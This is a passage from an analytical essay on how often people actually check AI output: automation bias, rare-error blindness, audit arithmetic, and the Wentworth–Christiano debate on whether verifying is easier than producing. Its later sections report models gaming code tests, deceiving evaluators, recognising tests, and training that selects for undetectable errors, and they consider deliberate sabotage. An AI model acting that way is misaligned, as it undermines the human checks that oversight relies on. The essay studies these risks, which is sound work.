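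The model may still fit *Noland*, since the lawyer's budget was plausibly close to zero. He didn't know that AI invents cases, so he saw nothing to guard against. In that case, the budget depends on what people believe about errors and who they expect to suffer from them, so those beliefs provide much of the explanation. Catalini and colleagues allow for one such influence, since they expect liability and insurance rules to raise the budget.

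Some of the Americans who told Kelley and colleagues why they don't check AI output said checking took too long or defeated the purpose of using AI. Others said they trusted the AI, or used it only for things that didn't matter. Kelley and colleagues don't report how many people gave each reason.

### Attention and responsibility

In the code review experiments, telling reviewers to look for security problems raised the share who found a password leak from 3% to 46%. The code was the same, so attention explains the difference, rather than the effort required to check.

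A general warning about AI may do less. In *Warning people about the risk of AI error*, people classified samples with the help of a biased AI system. Afterwards, 93% of those warned about errors said they had noticed some, compared with 81.6% of the others. The two groups gave similar estimates of how often the AI was wrong, about 24% and 21%. Noticing that a system makes errors is also easier than catching a particular one.

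Attention doesn't explain why nobody opened a source or scored a forecast. In some of those cases, each person may have expected somebody else to check. Two lawyers signed each of the briefs in *Withers*, some code reviewers thought security was someone else's job, and mathematicians and referees rely on each other to catch mistakes.

Adding a second checker can reduce how much gets checked. Suppose a lawyer working alone would check 60% of briefs. If two lawyers share the job and each independently checks 30%, together they will check only 51%. None of the six cases proves that this happened, because nobody recorded how often the same people check when alone.

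The last column of the table also suggests that the person who skips a check often isn't the one harmed by a missed error. A code reviewer doesn't suffer when strangers' passwords leak, and the author of a flawed proof bears more of the risk than the referee. But some lawyers file briefs without reading the cases, even though they can lose a lot of money if they miss an error.

### Reputation and delay

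Mathematicians read papers by established authors less closely, and some users treat AI similarly. A few people in Kelley and colleagues' survey checked the results at first, then stopped as they came to trust them.

This can be reasonable. If a system's error rate falls from 10% to 1%, its unchecked output becomes about as reliable as its earlier output was after a check that caught 91% of errors. But people may extend this trust to tasks on which the system has no record, or may not notice when its error rate rises. Reputation can also increase scrutiny, as when reviewers spent longer on code they believed an AI had written.

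Delay matters most for forecasts. Marking a clear forecast true or false takes about a minute, but nobody can do it until two years later, when the decision is over and the forecaster is busy with something else. In the cost model, this wait is a cost of checking. Forgetting may be a more accurate explanation, since a reminder takes almost no effort and removes much of the problem. Delay can't explain why citations go unread, though, because anyone can look those up immediately.

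### When errors become rare

As AI systems improve and make fewer errors, people may catch a smaller share of the errors that remain. The main evidence comes from visual search experiments, in which people look at many images and decide whether each contains a target, such as a weapon in a bag.

In 2005, Wolfe and colleagues found that people missed 7% of targets when half of the images contained one, but 30% when only 1% did, according to *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect*. Psychologists call this the low-prevalence effect. At those rates, people checking 1,000 images would miss 35 of 500 targets in the first case and 3 of 10 in the second. In the second case, about 0.3% of the images that people judged to have no target would contain one, compared with 0.07% if they still missed only 7% of targets.

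People can miss a target because they can't distinguish it from harmless objects, or because they want more evidence before they say "yes". *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) separated these two causes by combining 62 comparisons from 29 publications. The rarity of targets had no clear effect on people's ability to distinguish them, but it raised the evidence people required by 1.8 standard deviations, a very large effect. The analysis found no significant difference between professionals and novices.

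Requiring more evidence when weapons are rare minimizes the total number of mistakes. If half of all bags contain a weapon, the best answer is "yes" whenever a shape is more likely to appear in a bag with a weapon than in a bag without one. If only one bag in 100 contains a weapon, the shape has to be more than 99 times as likely to appear in a bag with one. But this reasoning treats a missed weapon as no worse than an unnecessary search, and most airports would consider it worse.

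The true effect may be smaller than 1.8. Small studies tended to report larger effects, perhaps because studies with weak results were less likely to appear in journals. Caruso and colleagues could also get usable data for fewer than half of the roughly 140 comparisons that qualified.

The effect also occurs in real work. In *If You Don’t Find It Often, You Often Don’t Find It*, Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013) added 50 mammograms with cancer and 50 without to a hospital's normal screening over nine months. Six radiologists later read all 100 in a session where half the cases had cancer. Radiologists missed a much higher percentage of these cancers in normal screening, where cancer was rare, than in the later session.

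The rarity of each kind of target may matter too. The Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed* describes a game in which players searched for 78 illegal items. They found 92% of the targets that appeared more than 1% of the time, but only 27% of those that appeared less than 0.15% of the time. Players had less practice with the rarest items, which could explain part of the difference.

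Not every study finds the effect. In *Visual Search of Experts in Medical Image Reading*, neither experts nor novices missed a larger share of the rarer lesions, possibly because the task was fairly easy.

Nobody seems to have tested whether people catch a smaller share of AI errors when those errors are rarer. The experiment in *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty* (2026) varied how many AI errors people saw, but measured their willingness to use the AI, not how many errors they caught. The code-review experiments didn't test this either, because every participant reviewed flawed code.

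The closest evidence may be *Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI* (2026), in which people labelled the kind of images developers use to train AI. They missed more targets when targets were rare. In one condition, where 10% of images contained a target, individuals missed more than half of the targets, and combining several people's answers raised the miss rate.

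A majority vote can miss more errors than a single reviewer. If three reviewers each miss 60% of errors independently, the majority misses about 65%. If any one of them can block an output, the three together miss only about 22%. So a team that expects errors to be rare should let any one reviewer block an output rather than take a vote.

The effect may not carry over fully to AI output. Reading code or a proof takes much longer than glancing at an image, and a reader can follow the reasoning. Immediate feedback also makes the effect larger in visual search, probably because it teaches people how rare targets are, but code reviewers seldom find out quickly what they missed.

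But the rarity of errors could still reduce checking in another way, because people who find nothing wrong in a hundred answers may stop looking, as some of Kelley and colleagues' respondents did. *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering* (Dewis, Hout and colleagues, 2026) studied 60 people searching for rare or common targets and concluded that drifting attention was the main cause of misses. Reviewers' attention seems likely to drift similarly when they read hundreds of sound pull requests.

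One possible remedy is to plant known errors in ordinary work. In *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*, Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026) mixed known targets into a search task and told people afterwards whether they had answered correctly. People then missed fewer rare targets, but the benefit depended on how often the planted targets were the same kind as the rare ones. A software team that planted SQL injections might therefore get better at finding SQL injections but not at noticing unchecked quantities.

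### Accepting wrong advice

People also miss common AI errors. Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's advice even when it is wrong. Researchers can measure it by planting errors in the advice.

In a randomized trial in Pakistan from June to August 2025, 44 physicians each had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases. All had completed 20 hours of training on AI, including how to evaluate its output critically. They could consult ChatGPT-4o's recommendations along with their usual resources. For half of the physicians, the researchers had inserted deliberate errors into the recommendations for three of the six cases.

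| Advice | Diagnostic reasoning score | Correct top diagnosis |
|---|---|---|
| No deliberate errors | 84.9% | 90.5% |
| Errors in three of six cases | 73.3% | 76.1% |
| Adjusted difference (percentage points) | −14.0 | −18.3 |

These results come from *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*. The averages include the three cases with sound advice, so the effect on the three with flawed advice was probably larger. If both groups did equally well when the advice was sound, physicians who got flawed advice were correct about 62% of the time on the flawed cases, nearly 29 points below the comparison group. NEJM Clinician reports that about 70% of participants in each group consulted ChatGPT. If the flawed advice affected only the physicians who consulted it, the drop among them was about 41 points.

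Part of this drop comes from losing good advice rather than from automation bias. The comparison group had good advice, so a physician who recognised and ignored every planted error would still have had less help. Researchers need a third group with no AI to separate the two effects.

*Thinking — Fast, Slow, and Artificial* (Shaw and Nave, 2026) included such a group. In three experiments, more than 1,300 people worked on reasoning problems that have a tempting wrong answer. In a well-known problem of this type, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs $1 more than the ball. Many people answer that the ball costs 10 cents, but it costs 5. Some participants could consult a chatbot, which the researchers had set up to give either the right answer or a confident wrong one.

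Participants who consulted the chatbot were 25 percentage points more accurate than people without AI when it was right, and 15 points less accurate when it was wrong. According to the Ars Technica passage quoted in *"Cognitive surrender" leads AI users to abandon logical thinking, research finds*, participants accepted faulty reasoning 73.2% of the time and overruled it 19.7% of the time. Anyone can check an answer to the bat-and-ball problem by adding two numbers, so the effort of checking is a poor explanation for why participants accepted faulty reasoning so often.

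Experience makes people less likely to accept wrong AI suggestions, but even experts often accept them. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions from a supposed AI system. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to establish the system's reputation, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. When the suggestion was wrong, accuracy fell from 79.7% to 19.8% among inexperienced radiologists and from 82.3% to 45.5% among very experienced ones. Nearly a third of the later suggestions were wrong, so rarity can't explain these misses.

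Rewards for accuracy also help. Wharton Executive Education's *Thinking Fast, Slow, Artificially* (2026) reports that Shaw and Nave's participants were far more likely to override wrong answers when they had incentives and immediate feedback. The Next Web's *AI advice made people three times less accurate but twice as confident* describes a different experiment, in which people were given an AI model that was usually wrong on the questions. Paying them for accuracy raised the share of correct answers from 9% to 16%, but people without AI got 27% right.

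Feedback therefore seems to reduce automation bias but worsen the low-prevalence effect. This is probably because Shaw and Nave's chatbot was wrong about half the time, so feedback taught people to doubt it. If an AI system is wrong once in 200 answers, accurate feedback will mostly teach people to trust it.

These experiments may exaggerate what happens in practice. *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* points out that most randomized studies of AI-assisted diagnosis have used fixed written cases or structured tasks, whereas a doctor with a real patient can ask more questions. In a trial with real patients, *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* found no detectable difference between the notes of physicians who had a chatbot's assessment and those who didn't. This is evidence against wholesale copying,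 but the comparison had no planted errors, so it can't show how many errors the physicians would have caught.

### What narrows the gap

Lean comes closest to closing the verification gap, but it checks only whether each step of a proof follows. It applies the same check regardless of the author's reputation or how rare errors are. People still have to read the formal statement, and all the causes of skipped checks apply to them.

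An easy-to-run checking program isn't enough if nobody has to use it, so a project or conference can require submissions to pass it before accepting them. This works only for faults the program can recognise, so it helps more with proofs than with advice about heat pumps.

Telling people what to look for had the largest measured effect on whether they caught faults that only a person would notice, but nobody has measured whether it still works after they have checked 99 changes with nothing wrong. Agarwal and colleagues studied 3,100 documents by software developers and concluded that AI can strengthen or weaken code review, depending on the team's expertise and how it organises the work. They built this theory from opinions and offer it for others to test.

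The experiments with payments suggest that incentives reduce uncritical acceptance but don't eliminate it. The effect of sanctions on lawyers is harder to judge without a count of AI-assisted briefs, and a fine can't motivate lawyers to check for invented cases if they don't know that AI invents them.

Records matter most for forecasts, but Open Philanthropy's overdue predictions show that keeping a record doesn't ensure anyone returns to it. Nobody has compared similar organisations with and without such records, so their effect on the checking rate hasn't been measured.

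## Whether partial checking is enough to make AI output safe

The remedies people have tried narrow the verification gap without closing it. Whether that is good enough depends on what the checking is for. The verifiability reply, that people can safely use AI of unproven alignment because they can check its output, rests on four premises:

- People can check the outputs that matter.
- They do check them.
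- Their checks find the dangerous errors.
- They act on what they find before it does harm.

The reply depends on all four premises. Suppose each holds for 90% of dangerous errors, and that they fail independently. People would then stop 0.9⁴, or about 66%, of those errors, and about a third would get through even though each premise was mostly true.

The gap most weakens the claims that people check AI output and that their checks work, because people in the six cases skipped many checks and missed many errors when they did check. There is less evidence about whether people act on what they find. Mozilla's developers fixed the bugs that AI found in Firefox, but people usually score forecasts too late to act on the results.

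The six cases better support the claim that people *can* check AI output, but researchers have argued about it for years, mostly over whether verifying work is easier than producing it.

### Is verifying easier than producing?

A problem is "in NP" if, roughly, a computer can quickly verify a proposed solution, as with Sudoku. Most computer scientists believe that some problems in NP are much harder to solve than to verify, and many people take this as a sign that verifying is easier in general.

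The alignment researcher John Wentworth thinks this proves very little. NP contains only problems whose solutions are easy to verify, so it can't show that verifying is easier than solving in general. His counterexample is writing a program that halts, meaning that it eventually stops instead of running forever. Anyone can write one, but no method can determine, for every possible program, whether it halts.

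The comparison lets the writer choose a very simple program, while the verifier has to cope with any program. People who delegate work are in the verifier's position because they don't control what comes back, so the comparison applies to them even if it seems unfair.

In an online exchange with Wentworth, Paul Christiano, another alignment researcher, replied that people can reject output they can't check. If he asks for a pile of sand more than six inches tall and gets one so close to six inches that he can't tell whether it's tall enough, he can ask for a taller one. If he can't tell whether a program halts, he can ask for one that obviously does.

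This works when the person notices they are unsure. It doesn't help with work that looks correct but is wrong, like the theorem about the two Higgs doublet model. Christiano accepts that such cases exist, but expects that somebody could point out the mistake and that he would then recognise it. He argues that it is extremely hard to tell whether code has a security problem, but quite easy to confirm a correct claim that it has one. He had looked at entries from a contest for deceptively written programs, and thought laypeople could recognise the trick fairly quickly once someone showed it to them.

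Wentworth replied that people wouldn't notice the really difficult examples, so not having seen any is weak evidence that they are rare. Christiano suggested looking at cases where people can learn the truth even if they can't follow the reasoning. For example, if Alice claims that a program is vulnerable and nobody understands her argument, she can still prove the claim by attacking the program.

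Mozilla's experience supports Christiano on this point, because its system's tests made even a 20-year-old bug easy to confirm. But another participant in the exchange objected that confirming a reported flaw does not establish that none are left. People can keep fixing reported problems without learning when to stop.

*My AI Model Delta Compared To Christiano* (Wentworth, 2024) extends the argument to ordinary shopping. Wentworth expects that if he researched any one product in his house in depth, such as his keyboard, carpet, refrigerator or flip-flops, he would usually find it worse than it should be, with flaws he hadn't noticed but would gladly have paid to remove. Manufacturers have little reason to fix such flaws because buyers don't know what to look for. He and Christiano have debated at length whether single-hose portable air conditioners are an example.

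He expects the same to happen when people delegate alignment research to AI, and that they will get work that is bad in ways they didn't know to look for. He still thinks there is a significant chance that delegating most of it will succeed, but he doesn't expect it to work in general.

Even if Wentworth is right about the flaws in his refrigerator, he couldn't have built a better one, so his example shows that verifying can be easier than producing and still not easy enough. A commenter on his essay pointed out that a buyer only needs a product that improves their life, and can live with flaws that would take weeks of research to find. That is a good argument for buying refrigerators, but a weaker one for relying on AI output whose hidden flaws could be dangerous.

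### The case that evaluation is easier

In *Why I'm optimistic about our alignment approach*, Jan Leike (2022), who then worked on alignment at OpenAI, gives many examples on the other side. He argues that football fans can tell who is winning without being able to play well, that shoppers can compare smartphones they could never build, and that employers judge people's work in a small fraction of the time the work takes. The exceptions, he says, are products that buyers can't evaluate, such as nutritional supplements, and poor ones often flood the market. Wentworth thinks buyers can't evaluate most products.

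In Leike's example from research, writing a paper for NeurIPS, an AI conference, typically takes more than 1,000 hours, while four reviewers might spend three hours each on it. Yet when two committees judged the same papers, they agreed on whether to accept them 77% of the time.

That is better than chance, but the committees would agree on 62.5% of the papers even if each accepted a quarter of them at random. Agreement also doesn't show that the reviewers looked for every kind of fault. At the 2025 conference, papers with invented references got past at least three reviewers each.

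Leike hopes to have AI do alignment research while people concentrate on evaluating it. If nobody could evaluate such research, he argues, humans would be in trouble even without AI, because a person who solved alignment couldn't convince anyone else. This is a strong reason to think experts could recognise a good solution if they studied it for long enough. But it doesn't show that they could keep up with thousands of AI-written papers, given that two or three specialists had to referee each $12 proof in the First Proof project.

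He also lists exceptions. It is easier to write your own signature than to judge whether a scrawl is yours. Work designed to mislead may be much harder to evaluate than honest work. If people suspect that a program is dangerous, they can't just run it to see what happens, so rewriting it from scratch could be easier than finding a hidden flaw.

AI can help with the evaluation. In the talk *Supervising AI on Hard Tasks*, Leike (2023) describes one language model writing a large program and another pointing out possible bugs, which a person then confirms or dismisses. This relies on the difference Christiano described between finding a flaw and confirming one. In an experiment, AI-written criticisms helped people find about 50% more flaws in summaries of texts.

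A 50% improvement matters less when the starting rate is low. In the code-review experiment, 21% of reviewers found the unchecked quantity. A 50% improvement would raise that to about 32%, and about two thirds would still miss it.

Leike would repeat the process for harder tasks, using assistants that people have evaluated with the help of simpler assistants. He says the difficulty is knowing when to trust an assistant whose work people can no longer judge directly. To test whether assistance works, he proposes planting flaws in real answers and comparing how many of the flaws people find with and without help. That would measure the detection rate, but only for the kinds of flaw that somebody thought to plant.

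### Research that is hard to evaluate

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith thinks that whether partial checking is enough depends on the kind of research. In a 2025 essay on automating alignment research, he describes three ways people judge work. Sometimes they try to improve a number, such as a measure of how well a model predicts text. In most sciences, people ask vaguer questions, such as whether an experiment supports its interpretation, but they can run another experiment or check the mathematics. In philosophy, futurism and some political debates, they can only think and argue, and they never see the answer.

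Much alignment research resembles ordinary science. For example, a researcher who claims that a new training method makes a model lie less can train a model that way and count the lies. Carlsmith is fairly optimistic about evaluating such work, because people have a good record of evaluating similar work in physics and biology. He is more worried about conceptual research, such as identifying how a future system might become dangerous or deciding whether an overall safety plan is sound. Experts still disagree about which conceptual work is good.

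He proposes automating the empirical research first and using it to improve the methods for evaluating everything else. There are signs that the first step is feasible. In 2026, Anthropic tested whether AI agents could devise training methods that reduce ten common alignment failures, including deception. The agents' best method did better than ideas from experienced researchers and still worked on a model 4.5 times as large. Benchmarks made the methods easy to compare, and the best one also held up in a separate audit of the model's behaviour.

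Leike (2026), in *Alignment is not solved*, reports that his colleagues at Anthropic spent much of 2025 on methods for overseeing "hard fuzzy tasks" and made little progress. He still thinks people can automate much of alignment research, because they have found ways to measure progress in many of its areas.

But somebody eventually has to combine the measurements into a judgement about whether a system is safe to use. Carlsmith says that this is at least partly conceptual work. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026), from the UK government's AI Security Institute, examines a plan in which AI agents would build such safety cases for each new generation of agents. Repeating an experiment would probably expose a wrong result, but people might rely on a wrong safety case before anyone found the error.

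### A meaningful chance of catching a fault

People evaluating a piece of work may not need to catch everything wrong with it. Wentworth told Christiano that reviewing papers is easier than writing them only because nobody expects reviewers to find every problem. If the penalty for missing one were death, he said, almost nobody would feel competent to review. Christiano answered that nobody would feel competent to write papers either if errors carried the same penalty. He agreed that checks don't catch fraud with very high probability, but said that a "meaningful probability of being caught" is just what delegating work to AI requires.

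How much protection does that give? Suppose that people audit a share *p* of a system's outputs, chosen at random, and that an audit finds a fault with probability *d*, the detection rate. The chance that they catch the fault in any one output is *pd*, and the chance that they miss it is 1 − *pd*. If the same fault appears in *m* outputs, they miss every copy with probability (1 − *pd*)^*m*. The chance that they catch it at least once is therefore

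1 − (1 − pd)^m

In the table below, the first column of results uses invented figures. The other two combine the share of agents' pull requests that had a human reviewer (16%) with the detection rates for two planted flaws. These two columns are only illustrations, because the pull requests weren't a random sample and the detection rates come from experiments with human-written code.

| Copies of the fault | 10% audited, 50% detected | 16% audited, 21% detected (unchecked quantity) | 16% audited, 3% detected (password leak) |
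|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 3% | 0.5% |
| 10 | 40% | 29% | 5% |
| 50 | 92% | 82% | 21% |
| 100 | 99% | 97% | 38% |

Christiano's reply works well against recurring faults. If an AI system adds £2 too much to every delivery charge, people who audit a tenth of orders and notice half of the mistakes in those orders will almost certainly catch the fault, on average at the 20th order. The shop can then correct the program and refund about £40.

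The same audit has only a 5% chance of catching a fault that occurs once. That may not matter if the fault is one wrong delivery charge, but it matters if the fault publishes every customer's address, because that can't be undone. To have a 95% chance of stopping a single fault, people would have to audit every output and notice 95% of the faults.

One participant in the discussion of Wentworth's essay described a harder case, an expensive project that a company can attempt only once and that fails if any of its 100 workers makes a mistake. If each worker's part is 99% likely to be right after checking, the project has a 37% chance of success. To raise that to 95%, the company would have to reduce the risk of a mistake in each part to about one in 2,000. Another participant replied that faults a reviewer misses need not be disastrous if the system can tolerate errors, which is the purpose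 of Firefox's layers of protection.

The formula assumes that each copy of a fault gives people an independent chance to notice it, which is often false. A detection rate of 50% could mean that auditors have an even chance of noticing any fault, or that they always recognise half of all faults and never recognise the other half. The difference doesn't matter for a single copy, but with 50 copies the chance of catching the fault is 92% in the first case and about 50% in the second, where more copies would barely raise it. The code-review evidence suggests that real reviewers are somewhere between the two. Most people who missed the unchecked quantity missed it again after a warning, and changes to Chromium OS with more reviewers fared no better.

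AI auditors could make this problem worse. A reader of *Alignment is not solved* commented that science corrects its errors because different groups make different mistakes. If one model or a few closely related ones did all the work in a field, the reader added, the same mistake might appear everywhere. Something similar may have happened in *Noland*, where several AI systems checked the same brief.

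A low probability of detection also doesn't deter AI systems the way it can deter people. An accountant might decide against stealing £1,000 because of a 5% chance of going to prison. Developers can retrain or withdraw a system after catching a fault, which protects people from later copies, but they can't assume that the prospect of this will change how the system behaves beforehand.

### Errors selected to pass

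The arithmetic so far treats *d* as fixed, which is reasonable for accidental errors because they occur regardless of how people check. But developers also train AI systems on the results of checks, and this can change which errors remain.

Suppose that a system makes 50 obvious errors and 50 subtle ones in every 1,000 outputs. Evaluators catch 90% of the obvious errors and 10% of the subtle ones. Developers then train the system on the evaluators' judgements, and the training removes each kind of error in proportion to how often the evaluators catch it:

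| Invented example | Errors | Caught | Missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Obvious errors before training | 50 | 45 | 5 |
| Subtle errors before training | 50 | 5 | 45 |
| *All errors before training* | *100* | *50* | *50* |
| Obvious errors after training | 5 | 4.5 | 0.5 |
| Subtle errors after training | 45 | 4.5 | 40.5 |
| *All errors after training* | *50* | *9* | *41* |

The training has halved the number of errors the system makes. But the detection rate has fallen from 50% to 18%, although the evaluators are as careful as before. If the developers count only the errors the evaluators catch, they will see a fall of 82%, from 50 to 9. The number of missed errors has fallen by only 18%, from 50 to 41.

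This can happen even if the system has no intention to deceive. The result could also be worse than in the example, because evaluators who approve a wrong answer reward the system for it, which may make such answers more common.

Leike predicted in 2022 that models trained on human judgements would eventually learn to fool their evaluators. Experiments in 2024 showed that training on human approval could make a model's wrong answers more convincing to the people judging them.

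According to *Alignment is not solved*, several models that developers had trained heavily by trial and error, including some from early 2025, gamed the tests of their code or often deceived people in evaluations. Anthropic's later models behaved much better, and Leike reports that fairly simple changes to training reduced one serious kind of misbehaviour to almost zero in tests. OpenAI's and Google's models also improved.

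The main evidence for this comes from automated audits, in which one AI system tries to get another to misbehave and a third judges the result. Leike calls this the best measure available but very imperfect. Some models showed signs of recognising that they were being tested, though he thinks this explains only a small part of the improvement at Anthropic. The company also uses the audits to decide which changes to make, so, like the developers in the example, it could remove detected misbehaviour faster than undetected misbehaviour. The improvement is probably real, but its size is harder to establish.

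Leike wrote in January 2026 that people could still read and understand what models produced, which made many current safety methods possible. Few people will ever read all of Anthropic's proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, but the proof-checking program Lean has verified it, while no such program exists for safety plans.

A system that deliberately sabotaged its work would be more dangerous than one with errors left over from training. Carlsmith thought it quite unlikely that the models of 2025 were secretly pursuing power. He warned that if later models did, science's good record of evaluating research would be less reassuring, because scientists have seldom had to deal with colleagues trying to mislead them. He would still expect experiments and formal proofs to limit a saboteur more than argument alone would.

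### Checking where the stakes are high

People can concentrate their checks on the few outputs that could do serious harm and let most of the others through unchecked, and the arithmetic strongly supports doing so.

Suppose a team has 1,000 outputs, of which 20 are high-stakes, meaning a flaw in them could do serious harm. Among both the high-stakes outputs and the rest, 10% are flawed. The team has time for 100 checks, each of which finds a flaw half the time. If it checks 100 outputs at random, an average of 1.9 of the 2 high-stakes flaws will remain. If it checks each of the 20 high-stakes outputs five times, and the checks are independent, only about 0.06 will remain. The team will miss about five more flaws in the low-stakes outputs, but a serious accident will be about 30 times less likely.

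The best answer to the low checking rates in the six cases is that a small rate could be safe if it covered the right outputs. Nobody needs to open the source behind every search summary, for example.

But the team has to know which outputs those are. If it overlooks five of the 20, those five will together contain half a dangerous flaw on average, and the total risk will be almost nine times as high as with perfect sorting. The stakes aren't always obvious. The change to the online shop's delivery charges looked trivial, and a reviewer would have had to read the code to learn that it also exposed customers' addresses.

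Repeated checks also help less when the checkers have the same blind spots. If half of the dangerous flaws were of a kind that no checker on the team could recognise, one of the two would remain however often they looked. The team would do better to use different methods, such as a specialist reviewer and a set of tests.

Nor do high stakes ensure that people check. The lawyers who filed invented cases were risking their own careers.

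A team can reduce the need for checks by making faults easier to reverse. It could release the new delivery program to 1% of customers first, or give an agent a copy of the database instead of the original. A fault might then affect only a few small cases at first, and sampling would have a chance of catching it before it did more damage. This doesn't help once information has leaked, since nobody can take it back.

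In 2022, Leike proposed a stricter rule for AI-written alignment research, which was to discard anything that people can't rigorously evaluate. Under that rule, the verifiability reply would no longer depend on how much people check, because they would never rely on unchecked work. But in the invented example at the start, where people checked half of the verifiable outputs, they could use at most 43% of what the system produced. They would also have to judge correctly whether they had evaluated the work rigorously enough, which is hardest for conceptual work such as a safety case.
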